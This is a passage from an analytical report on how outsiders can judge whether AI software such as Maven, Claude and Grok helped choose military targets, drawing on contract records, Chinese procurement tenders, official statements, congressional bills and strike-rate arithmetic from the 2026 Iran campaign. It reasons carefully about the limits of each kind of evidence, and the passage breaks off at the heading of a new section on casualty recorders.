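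Thropp (2024), a trade reporter, matched the award with a press release issued three months earlier by the Kentucky National Guard to explain what the system did. According to the Guard, the software worked alongside a tool called Broad Area Search – Targeting to "scan and identify enemy systems". In September 2024, Palantir won a further Maven contract worth about $100 million. GovConWire reported that this time the announcement listed "joint fires and targeting workflows" among the uses.

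*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the May contract would extend the system to thousands of people at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or of a particular kind. Palantir executives named the five to reporters, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). One was Central Command, which would direct the war against Iran two years later. Another was Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, so even the first five commands probably included many users whose work did not involve finding targets.

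On 20 May 2025, modification P00005 added $795 million for software licences, raising the contract's ceiling to $1.275 billion. The ceiling is the most the government may order, and actual orders can be far lower. When DefenseScoop asked who would get the new licences, an Army official replied that "no acquisition decisions have been made" and referred the reporter back to the Pentagon, which gave no further details. HigherGov's entry for the contract, last updated that September, shows 23% of the ceiling used, or about $293 million, but also lists nearly $329 million as obligated, meaning legally committed. By either figure, the military had committed about a quarter of the ceiling 16 months into the contract.

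The entry lists the contract as having "no subcontracting possibilities", so outsiders cannot use it to trace subcontractors. Outside suppliers are nonetheless important to Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank whose researchers saw unpublished Palantir documents, explains that the system's language features have run on Anthropic's Claude. Outsiders could learn of that link from Palantir's November 2024 announcement that it was bringing Claude to classified networks. Contract notices are still more reliable than even a well-informed summary. CSIS dates the addition of Maven Smart System work to the billion-dollar contract to autumn 2025, but the original announcement named the system in May 2024.

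In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a long-term programme with its own budget line, by the end of the fiscal year in September. The budget request for fiscal 2027 included more than $1.5 billion to widen access to the system. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users had passed 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January.

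James Mazol, the official who gave those numbers, linked the growth to the Iran war. But there had been just over 20,000 users in May 2025, so the number grew about two and a half times in the eight months before January and roughly doubled in the eight months after. A researcher who saw only the licence orders could not have told that a war had begun. Not every user chooses targets, either. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that the system now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting.

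Officials' speeches provided the proof that the military used Maven in the campaign. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House's count of all targets struck in that period was nearly the same, so Stanley was crediting Maven with a part in the campaign as a whole. He did not say how many of the 13,000 targets Maven had found, or which ones.

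Poland has just begun to leave a similar paper trail. On 27 November 2026, its defence ministry signed a contract worth about $300 million for five years' access to Maven, according to Weeks (2026), in *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, also reported the deal. The contract is strong evidence that Poland will have the software, but not that any Polish officer has used it to pick a target.

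### Misleading labels

British notices can be more explicit than American ones. In July 2025 the Ministry of Defence invited bids for AI software for Project ASGARD, the army's prototype targeting system, and said the work would focus on the "Decide" part of the "target acquisition cycle". The following January it named 26 companies that had won places. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), by the British campaign group Drone Wars, describes them as having contracts to develop an AI targeting system.

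A company on the list does not necessarily write software that ranks targets, because the tender divides the work into five lots and the company may have won only one. One lot covers checking and cataloguing data, another covers computing and storage near the front, and a third includes training and consultancy. The tender's value is also unclear. Drone Wars found some indications that £180 million to £216 million was the total and others that it was the amount for each lot. If it is for each lot, the total is between £900 million and £1.08 billion, which is close to the "more than £1 billion" that the ministry says is funding ASGARD.

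Programme names are a poor guide to what a programme does. Britain has committed £1.8 billion to a Digital Targeting Web. General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped write the defence review that proposed it, told a parliamentary committee that he regretted the word "targeting" because the system covers command and control in general. Different projects can also share a name. Drone Wars lists an air force AI programme called Omnia, about which the ministry refuses to give details, and also mentions a £2 billion contract with Omnia to train soldiers. Someone searching only for the name could easily attribute the £2 billion to the AI programme.

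A supplier's name can also mislead. Palantir is best known for Maven, but *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (Terrill, 2026) describes an award for keeping track of ammunition.

Contracts for general-purpose products are harder to interpret, because outsiders may be unable to learn how a product is used even from an accurate description. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to build prototypes for "a variety of mission areas", a phrase that could cover drafting emails or ranking targets. Cloud contracts are no more informative. In the Israeli case, outsiders needed leaked usage data and officers' accounts to connect Microsoft's services with intelligence work.

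### The $75 billion estimate

Researchers trying to measure the total amount of this buying face the same difficulties on a larger scale. The most quoted American figure comes from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) estimates that the Defense Department has allocated "at least some $75 billion" to AI-driven programmes since 2016.

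The report behind the figure is more cautious. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, wrote that spending forecasts indicate that the cost of AI-related programmes "could surpass" $75 billion. Four of their examples account for $66 billion:

- Up to $22 billion for Microsoft to make augmented-reality headsets for soldiers
- $25 billion for Golden Dome, a missile defence project
- Up to $10 billion for Palantir's agreement with the Army
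- About $9 billion for autonomous aircraft through 2029

Much of this is money the government has not spent and may never spend. Microsoft's partnership with the Army did not produce an effective headset, and the Army has since moved the contract to Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons. Palantir's total defence revenue in fiscal 2025 was $903 million, a small fraction of the ceiling on its Army agreement. Of the four, only the Palantir agreement clearly pays for software that helps officers choose ground targets, and it also pays for other products.

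But the estimate also excludes secret programmes and those in which the role of AI is unclear. Military intelligence bodies, which find targets, may classify some or all of their AI spending. The military's inventories of its AI projects are secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects by 2023. The $75 billion is therefore probably more than the military has already spent on the listed programmes and less than the value of all the AI it has bought. The estimate also doesn't show what share of the spending goes to targeting.

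Brookings, another think tank that tracks federal AI spending, searched for federal contracts whose descriptions contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It found 1,743 between September 2023 and March 2026, compared with 489 in the previous period of about 20 months. This method is easy to repeat and does not depend on forecasts. But it would miss the main Maven contract, which has neither term in its description, and would include chatbots bought by civilian agencies. Part of the increase may also come from officials using a fashionable term more often.

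### Nine thousand Chinese requests

Outsiders studying China have no speeches like Stanley's and must rely much more on procurement notices. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick out AI-related requests from a larger collection, and had a model translate them. They then read a large subset and checked the Chinese originals.

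The "AI-related" category includes virtual reality, smart manufacturing and data management, so the 9,000 requests are not a count of AI systems. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by task, because some were too vague and others covered several tasks, so the study doesn't show what share concerns targeting.

The researchers classified a request as targeting rather than surveillance if it explicitly mentioned a "target" or described a system for finding, identifying and tracking specific objects. In doubtful cases they looked for signs such as a demand for very precise data, which a missile needs but a general survey of shipping may not. The Chinese word for target, *mubiao*, is a weak sign on its own because it can also mean any object that a camera detects. They also included some requests about space that were too short to show whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital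 mechanics.

Most of the targeting requests concerned the early steps of finding, fixing and tracking. Units wanted software to recognise camouflaged people, pick out submarines by sound and combine satellite images with video. A few requests were for programs to assess damage after a strike. These details show what the PLA wanted and what it thought companies could build, which is more than most armies reveal. Probasco and colleagues suspect that the requests are so specific because the PLA hopes to attract commercial firms that have not worked with it before.

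A request alone is weak evidence that a system was fielded. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests that the requests were for experiments and prototypes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 70% of requests lead to an award, half of those awards produce a working product, and half of those products reach a unit that selects targets. The chance that a given request ends in a fielded targeting system is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 17.5%.

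Twenty separate requests for the same capability are much better evidence. If each had an independent 17.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.825²⁰, or about 98%. The true figure would be lower, because projects can fail for a shared reason, such as a lack of good training data. Even so, many requests together can show that an army very likely has some system of a given kind, even when no single request proves much. More contracts would not help with a particular strike, because they would not show which targets the software had found.

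Award notices bring an outsider closer to identifying a product. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, studied how the PLA draws on civilian AI and found that close to three-quarters of 338 organisations that had won AI-related contracts were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. A researcher who watched only China's big state arms companies would have missed most of these contract winners.

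Several later findings concern DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose models anyone can download. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters received the findings early and also looked at tenders itself. According to its report in the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that referred to Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. Reuters could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders, according to the version in BusinessWorld. The two counts cover the same subject and may include some of the same documents, so they are not fully independent. DeepSeek and the Chinese defence ministry did not respond to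 Reuters.

Few of the published examples are clearly about choosing targets. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a unit that in August 2025 wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison. Image comparison could help an analyst find a target or check a map. Another request was for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

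McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that procurement documents do not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. But elsewhere in their article, which argues for tighter limits on chip sales, they write that their findings show the PLA "is deploying" these models. The requests they quote show that units wanted the models, but confirming deployment would require further evidence, such as a delivery record or a photograph of the system in use. An absence of tenders would also prove little, because a unit with its own engineers could download DeepSeek's model without buying anything.

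### Records that disappear

The requests behind the CSET study are no longer online. Because of this, and because the documents are sensitive, Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual requests and ask readers with questions to contact them. Other researchers can judge the study's reasoning but cannot easily check a translation or look for requests the team overlooked. Anyone who studies military procurement has good reason to save a dated copy of a notice on the day they find it.

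American notices are becoming less informative in a different way. In 2025 the Army merged all 75 of its Palantir contracts into the single $10 billion agreement, which covers Maven licences along with much else. Researchers could previously follow the description and modifications of each contract, but they now depend on what the Army discloses about each order under one broad heading. Large technology firms also receive work as subcontractors to obscure "passthrough" companies, according to a paper from the Costs of War project that Common Dreams reported on, so searching for those firms among the main contractors will not find that work.

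Some orders do not identify a product. On 4 August 2026 Feinberg signed a one-page memo, "Funding Palantir", directing officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services through the following March. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, noted that the memo did not include the justifications that the rules require for no-bid work. The memo praised Palantir for helping the Pentagon understand delays in making munitions, so the money may have nothing to do with targeting. But when Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, asked what the money would buy, an official called such memos "standard practice" and declined to say.

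## Official answers, and the records behind them

A force can keep a detailed file on an air strike without recording which software helped find the target, in which case even an honest spokesman would have no record to check. A reporter can more safely assume that someone in the organization knows the answer when an official declines to say what a contract will buy.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

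On the night of 2 February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, in response to a drone attack that had killed three people at an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq while Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, was standing a few metres away. His brother Anmar said that rescue workers searched around the car with flashlights, and that he had to identify the remains they found.

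Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon quietly released a review accepting that the strikes had killed one civilian.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), based on a joint investigation with The Independent, connects the two admissions and identifies the civilian as al-Rawi. Reporters obtained a letter to his family, dated 29 January 2025, in which the Air Force chief of staff offered "condolences" but did not describe the strike. Al-Rawi's brother says the family received no compensation from the US military.

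In March 2026 the reporters asked Central Command whether AI had been the source of the error. A spokesperson replied that a "comprehensive internal investigation" had followed the strike and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

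Both answers could be truthful. Airwars has read many of the American military's civilian harm assessments, including more than 1,000 that the military released to The New York Times in 2022. The assessments are mainly meant to establish whether a report of civilian harm is credible, and none of them examined the technology used to choose the target. If reviewers never ask about software, the file will contain no sign of AI whether or not the planners used it. The first answer therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and should hardly change anyone's view of whether AI was used.

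In the second answer, the spokesperson said only that the command could not match this strike to Moore's group. A record of the software's part may still exist, since Maven may keep its own history of the target and the press office may not have asked for it. It is also odd that the command could not place the strike, because the Pentagon's own review had counted the death among that night's casualties. The case is good evidence that casualty reviews have not recorded the use of AI, but it is uncertain whether anyone could still reconstruct that use for this strike.

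Moore's statement is unusually useful for judging whether AI helped to find the target, because it concerned a single night rather than a whole war. But she did not say that the software had found every target. Computer vision that shows "where there might be threats" is used early in the search, and an informant or an intercepted call could have led the planners to the car.

### The label on intelligence reports

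The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and took over Project Maven, created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. Its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, acknowledged this in 2025, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

The label may not have existed when al-Rawi died, and even now it could easily fail to reach the record of a strike. Suppose the NGA sends out a labelled report that a certain building holds rockets. A targeting officer copies the building's location and function into a target file, a planner takes the coordinates from that file, and the pilot receives only the coordinates. Each person passes on the conclusion without the details of how someone reached it. If civilians die, reviewers start with the strike and its casualties and work backwards. A label on the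 original report helps its first reader decide how far to trust it, but it helps an investigator only if someone copies it into each later file. An analyst who checks a detection and writes it up in her own words might also reasonably decide that the report is no longer "AI-generated".

Officials have said more about Maven's speed than about its accuracy. Whitworth said Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. He also said a 20-person team using it at Fort Bragg had outperformed the 2,000-person cell that supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

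The best-known accuracy figures for Maven predate its use of language models. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. US officials also told Bloomberg that accuracy could drop below 30% in desert, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. Because these figures are old, they are not an error rate for the strikes on Iran. Even at the time, they didn't measure the chance that a strike would hit the wrong target, because analysts could reject a false detection.

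The Pentagon says in its latest annual report on its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, object that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. To judge accuracy, an outsider would need to know how many mistakes the assistant made and how many the staff caught.

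### Questions in Congress

In March 2026, while American aircraft were bombing Iran, reporters asked the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee what they knew about the AI involved. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman, did not know whether a person always took part in approving strikes. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. "My plate is full already. I'm not looking for detail like that." Adam Smith, the senior Democrat, said Congress needed "a lot more information" and promised to press for classified briefings. Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, was confident that a human was always in the loop. He may have seen evidence that Rogers had not, or he may have been repeating the policy.

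At a hearing that month, Senator Mark Kelly also asked Pentagon officials whether AI was informing targeting decisions in Iran and how much people were involved before each strike (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke about AI in general terms, telling the Senate Armed Services Committee at the end of April that it gave an advantage in "domain awareness, targeting cycles, you name it" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*).

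In June, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona made a more precise request. Her proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would require the Pentagon to report on its use of AI in the Iran strikes between 28 February and 10 June. The report would have to cover false positives, their consequences, and any case in which a system selected a target without a person's confirmation. It would be unclassified but could include a classified annex. Such a report would be far better than Hegseth's answer, although the Pentagon could meet most of the requirements with totals, without identifying any individual strike.

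Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two other policy groups and a university, and none from the Pentagon. The documents that the commission placed on the record included +972 Magazine's article on Lavender. Filing a copy did not confirm the article's claims, though a later writer might cite the congressional record as if it did.

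Other governments can be just as reticent, as the British defence ministry's silence about its Omnia programme shows.

### Records requests and lawsuits

A freedom-of-information request asks for documents that already exist. In the United States, an agency can withhold classified documents and need not create new ones to answer a question. A request for "all records showing whether AI helped to select this target" could therefore produce no records because they are secret, because nobody searched the right database, or because nobody made a record. The assessments released to The New York Times show that outsiders can sometimes obtain large numbers of internal reviews. They also show why the wording of the original form matters, since obtaining more reviews adds no information about AI if the form has no entry for software.

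The most specific official disclosure about AI in the Iran war came out of a lawsuit about air pollution. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's company xAI over 27 gas turbines in Mississippi that power its data centres. The government wanted the case dismissed, and in June it filed a statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. According to C4ISRNET (2026), Stanley said that US forces had used xAI's language model, Grok, to help deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in the first four days of the war. He also said that Grok runs in the Maven Smart System and supports "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment".

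Stanley made the statement under oath, so it is strong evidence that the military used Grok in the campaign. But he was trying to persuade a judge that national security depended on xAI's electricity, which gave him a reason to exaggerate Grok's role. He also did not explain what Grok had done. It could have proposed targets, summarised reports about them or drafted the orders.

Sources also disagree on the total number of targets. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) puts the number struck in those four days at nearly 2,000, which would mean Stanley was crediting Grok with a part in nearly all of them. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, give about 5,000 and write that Grok "generated" 2,000 of them, a stronger claim than Stanley is reported to have made.

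The plaintiffs had asked about turbines rather than military targets. They obtained a disclosure that the armed services committees had not managed to get in public, because the government, unusually, stood to gain from making it. A bereaved family suing over a strike would be asking for records that the government has strong reasons to withhold.

UN investigators cannot compel a state to open its target files. The two UN papers on the Lantos Commission's list (a General Assembly resolution and a briefing from the human rights office) cover military AI in general, not any particular strike.

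### Does the law require a state to know?

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but some of its rules also bind states as customary law.

Article 36 requires a state that acquires a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether using it would be unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software counts, since it does not itself attack anything. Even if Article 36 covers such software, a state reviews a system before using it, so the review could prove that the state had assessed Maven but not that Maven had found a particular car. The state also does not have to publish the result.

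Article 57 imposes a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, where "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. Völkerrechtsblog argues that this duty now extends to the software, so a commander must also consider how reliable the system behind a recommendation is. If that is right, somebody has to tell the commander that a program supplied the information, because she cannot judge the reliability of a source she does not know about. In a headquarters that handles thousands of targets, the only dependable way to tell her is through a written record.

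Woodcock and Dorsey consider the problem after a strike. Whether an attack was lawful depends partly on what the commander knew or should have known. AI systems spread that knowledge across many tools and people, which makes it harder to trace what information was available and who ignored it. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that states are responsible for knowing whether AI played a part in any strike they carry out.

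States must also investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces, and an investigator would want to see what the software had shown. But an accidental death is not in itself a suspected crime, and the military accepted al-Rawi's death as unintentional. If an officer had recklessly approved a program's suggestion, the only evidence might be in a record of what the software showed, which nobody was obliged to make.

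A government lawyer could reply that Article 57 governs the care people take before an attack and does not mention logs. On this reading, an officer who checks a car on live video and establishes that it belongs to a militia commander has verified the target, even if no one records that a program first flagged it. The lawyer could add that senators are drafting bills to require such records, which they would have little reason to do if international law already required them.

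This reply is a strong argument against a duty to disclose. No rule in the protocol obliges a state to show its target files to the public or to a victim's family. Shoker and Dorsey argue that states should have to demonstrate, in a way others can verify, that their use of these tools is lawful, but that is an argument about who should bear the burden of proof. The case for an internal record is stronger. A force that cannot tell which of its strikes relied on a program cannot find out whether the program is making mistakes, and it is hard to see how it could then take every feasible precaution with the next strike.

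### Reasons for silence

Governments rarely explain why they will not discuss the software behind a particular strike, but some of the reasons are easy to infer. An enemy who knows that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven can exploit those weaknesses. If the enemy also knew which of its lost positions a program had found and which an analyst had found, it could work out what the program detects. A government may also have promised an ally to keep shared data secret.

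Ministries also refuse to comment for the sake of consistency. If a ministry answers "no" whenever AI played no part, everyone will take "no comment" to mean yes. To keep its use of AI secret, it has to refuse to comment in every case.

But armed forces do not follow that policy. Moore discussed Maven's part in the strikes on Iraq while they looked like a success, and Stanley discussed Grok when it might help win a case. Central Command had little left to keep secret by March 2026, two years after Moore told Bloomberg how the military found its targets. By then the Pentagon had been privately investigating the Minab school strike for less than two weeks, and it still has not published its findings. Officials who discuss AI mostly when it reflects well on them give outsiders a biased sample.

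Secrecy is also no reason to go without records, since a force could record the software's role in every strike and show the records only to its own inspectors. But it would need inspectors, and Shoker and Dorsey point out that the Pentagon cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from roughly 40 to nine during 2025.

### Bills that would create the record

The United States may soon require at least part of this. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require records of target selection data and logic for autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository of system failures and near misses.

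Part of the committee's text comes from the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kelly had introduced six days earlier. The bill covers AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, and would require records of "human operator actions" detailed enough for a review after the attack. Such records could settle an argument about whether human review was only nominal. A log showing that an officer opened a target at 14:02:10 and approved it at 14:02:30 would support what B. said about Lavender better than any further interview could, provided that nobody had been able to alter the log. But the requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the Pentagon would brief the defence committees on its incident repository in secret.

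The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The bill would regulate targeting software less directly, by requiring the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons to software that supports decisions about the use of force, including programs for "target development", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported. The new rules would have to cover auditability and traceability, but the Pentagon would write them. One critic told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without asking Congress.

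A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), has sponsors from both parties, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For five years, it would require commanders to check each target of an AI-enabled system against a source that AI had not generated alone. This sensible precaution might have caught an outdated database entry. But the bill does not require anyone to record the check, so a later investigator would have to rely on the commander's account.

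None of this was law by mid-October. A vote to bring the Senate's bill to the floor had failed in July, and Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Negotiators from the two chambers normally produce a compromise bill for votes in December or January, and they could drop the record-keeping clauses from it.

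Even if those clauses survive, they may not answer the al-Rawi family's question. Just Security found that the Senate proposals give little guidance on what a force must keep to reconstruct a decision, and do not cover reviews after a strike has harmed civilians. A casualty reviewer could close a case without opening Maven's log, even if it recorded every detection and click.

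## Patterns in strike and casualty data

Armed forces that keep their target files secret often announce how many targets they have hit, because a large number sounds like success. Monitoring groups keep their own counts of strikes and the civilians killed in them. Outsiders have used both kinds of data to look for signs of AI use. Some argue that a campaign moved too fast for people to have prepared its targets unaided, and others compare civilian deaths before and after an AI system was introduced.

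### How many analysts would it take?

People need time to find, vet and validate a target before a crew attacks it. If a force strikes targets faster than its staff could have prepared them by hand, it probably used software for some of the work.

The Pentagon's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) puts the American total in the Iran war at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. The staff needed to prepare them is:

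**analysts = targets per day × hours per target ÷ hours per shift**

If each target takes eight hours of an analyst's time and analysts work ten-hour shifts, the force needs 342 × 8 ÷ 10, or about 274 analysts on duty every day. If software does most of the analysis and an analyst spends five minutes on each target, about three are enough. At the 20 seconds one Israeli officer said he spent on each name, a single person could clear the day's list in under two hours.

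Both the eight hours and the five minutes are assumptions, and 274 people is not an implausible number. More than 50,000 service members were supporting the operation by mid-March (Vergun, 2026), so 274 analysts would have been about 0.5% of them.

### Old lists and generous counting

The calculation also assumes that analysts prepared each day's targets that same day. But General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that the opening attack followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against these targets (Lopez, 2026, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*). CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* also traces the first day's more than 1,000 strikes to a list that Central Command had long kept.

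Caine later said that 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, meaning they appeared when aircraft were already in the air. That leaves about 9,000 that staff could have prepared earlier. At eight hours of preparation each, those would take 7,200 ten-hour shifts, which 29 analysts could complete in a year of 250 working days. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 9,000 were on the list before the war, but a small office with enough time could have produced them all without AI.

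The pace of strikes also depends on bombs, aircraft and crews. CSIS found that the pace eased after the first day, probably because the military was saving missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. It picked up between days 7 and 10, when the damage to Iran's air defences let American aircraft use bombs costing less than $100,000. After that it settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest.

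The official totals show a similar decline. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets, or 460 a day. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000, so the rate over the next 16 days was roughly 310 a day. The last nine days averaged about 220. CSIS suspects that the military also added targets more slowly once it had used up the original list, because developing new ones takes time.

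A "target" can be almost any size. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) breaks the 13,000 targets down into categories that include more than 700 "mine systems" and about 800 attack drone targets. The categories add up to roughly 7,500, leaving about 5,500 undescribed. The same page seems to use "strikes" and "targets" interchangeably, referring to more than 2,000 "strikes" on Iran's command structures and, a few lines later, to more than 2,000 command and control "targets".

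Armed Conflict Location & Event Data, a monitoring group, recorded only 3,145 American and Israeli attacks in Iran by early June, according to Newsweek's *100 Days of Iran War* (2026). The group counts a strike as one event even if it involved dozens of missiles. If the American figure typically counts four targets per site, such as an airfield's runway, fuel store and two hangars, then 342 targets a day is about 86 sites. At eight hours per site, the work would need 68 analysts.

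### The first 100 hours

The best-known comparison is Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), published a week into the war. The United States had declared more than 2,000 targets in four days. Israel had given no total, so Airwars took the 500 targets it announced for the first day and assumed the same daily rate continued. Together, that made about 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours. The American-led campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014, had taken six months to hit just over 3,000. Airwars concluded that AI was probably feeding into American target lists, though it said exactly how remained unclear.

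The comparison is good evidence of a more intense campaign. Even excluding Israel, the American rate was about 500 targets a day, compared with 17 a day in the earlier campaign against Islamic State. The comparison is much weaker evidence of AI use, because the United States was relying most heavily on its old target list in the first 100 hours. Islamic State also had no navy or national air defence network for planners to catalogue in advance.

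The figure has also changed as people have repeated it. Shoker and Dorsey write that the United States credits AI with "generating roughly 1,000 targets per day in Iran". Airwars' figure of 1,000 a day counted targets that two air forces had struck, whether or not AI had found them.

Earlier campaigns provide a check on the argument. The figures below are from Airwars, except those for the two wars in Iraq and the American total for Iran in 2026. The number of strikes for 1991 is from The Strategist's *Graph of the week* (2014). The total for the 2003 invasion is from Air Force Magazine (2003), which drew on the U.S. Air Force's official report, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003). The 2003 average is a minimum because that report came out on 30 April, so its total covers at most about the first six weeks of the invasion.

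| Campaign | Announced total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 (US-led coalition) | Over 42,000 strikes in 43 days | About 980 strikes |
| Iraq, 2003 (US-led coalition) | 19,898 targets in six weeks or less | At least 460 targets |
| Gaza, October 2023 (Israel) | 11,000 targets in 23 days | 478 targets |
| Yemen, 2025 (US) | Over 1,000 targets in 52 days | About 20 targets |
| Iran, June 2025 (Israel) | 900 targets in 12 days | 75 targets |
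| Iran, 2026 (US) | Over 13,000 targets in 38 days | 342 targets |

Airwars writes that air forces rarely declared more than 250 targets in a day before October 2023. The 2003 invasion of Iraq averaged more than that, 14 years before Maven existed. But most of those targets did not come from a prepared list. Some 78% of the effort went to supporting ground troops, and StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2003) says many of the "target requests" were for bombers to patrol an area. Without the ground support, about 4,300 targets remain, or roughly 100 a day over six weeks. The pace in Iran was therefore unusual for a campaign fought from the air. The 2003 total still shows that a force can announce a very high number of targets without target-finding software if its pilots find much of what they bomb.

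A slow campaign does not show that AI was absent. The United States already had Maven when it bombed Yemen in 2025 at about 20 targets a day, and a year later it struck Iran 17 times as fast. The difference reflects what the United States wanted to destroy in each campaign at least as much as what its software could do.

A high strike rate is stronger evidence when a force sustains it after its target list should have run out. +972 Magazine reported that in earlier fighting, Israel's air force ran out of worthwhile targets when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. In October 2023 it averaged 478 a day in Gaza for more than three weeks. The army had either found a faster way to produce targets or lowered its standard for what counted as one, and the officers who spoke to +972 described both. For the same reason, the weeks after day 10 of the Iran war are more informative than the first 100 hours.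 So are the 4,000 dynamic targets, about 105 a day, which staff had to handle at short notice.

Airwars was right about AI in the Iran campaign. American officials later credited Maven with helping to choose targets, Klare reported. But The Washington Post had already reported that Claude was part of the targeting process when Airwars published its analysis, so the case doesn't show that the pace of strikes alone would have been enough to reach that conclusion.

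### How casualty recorders build a case

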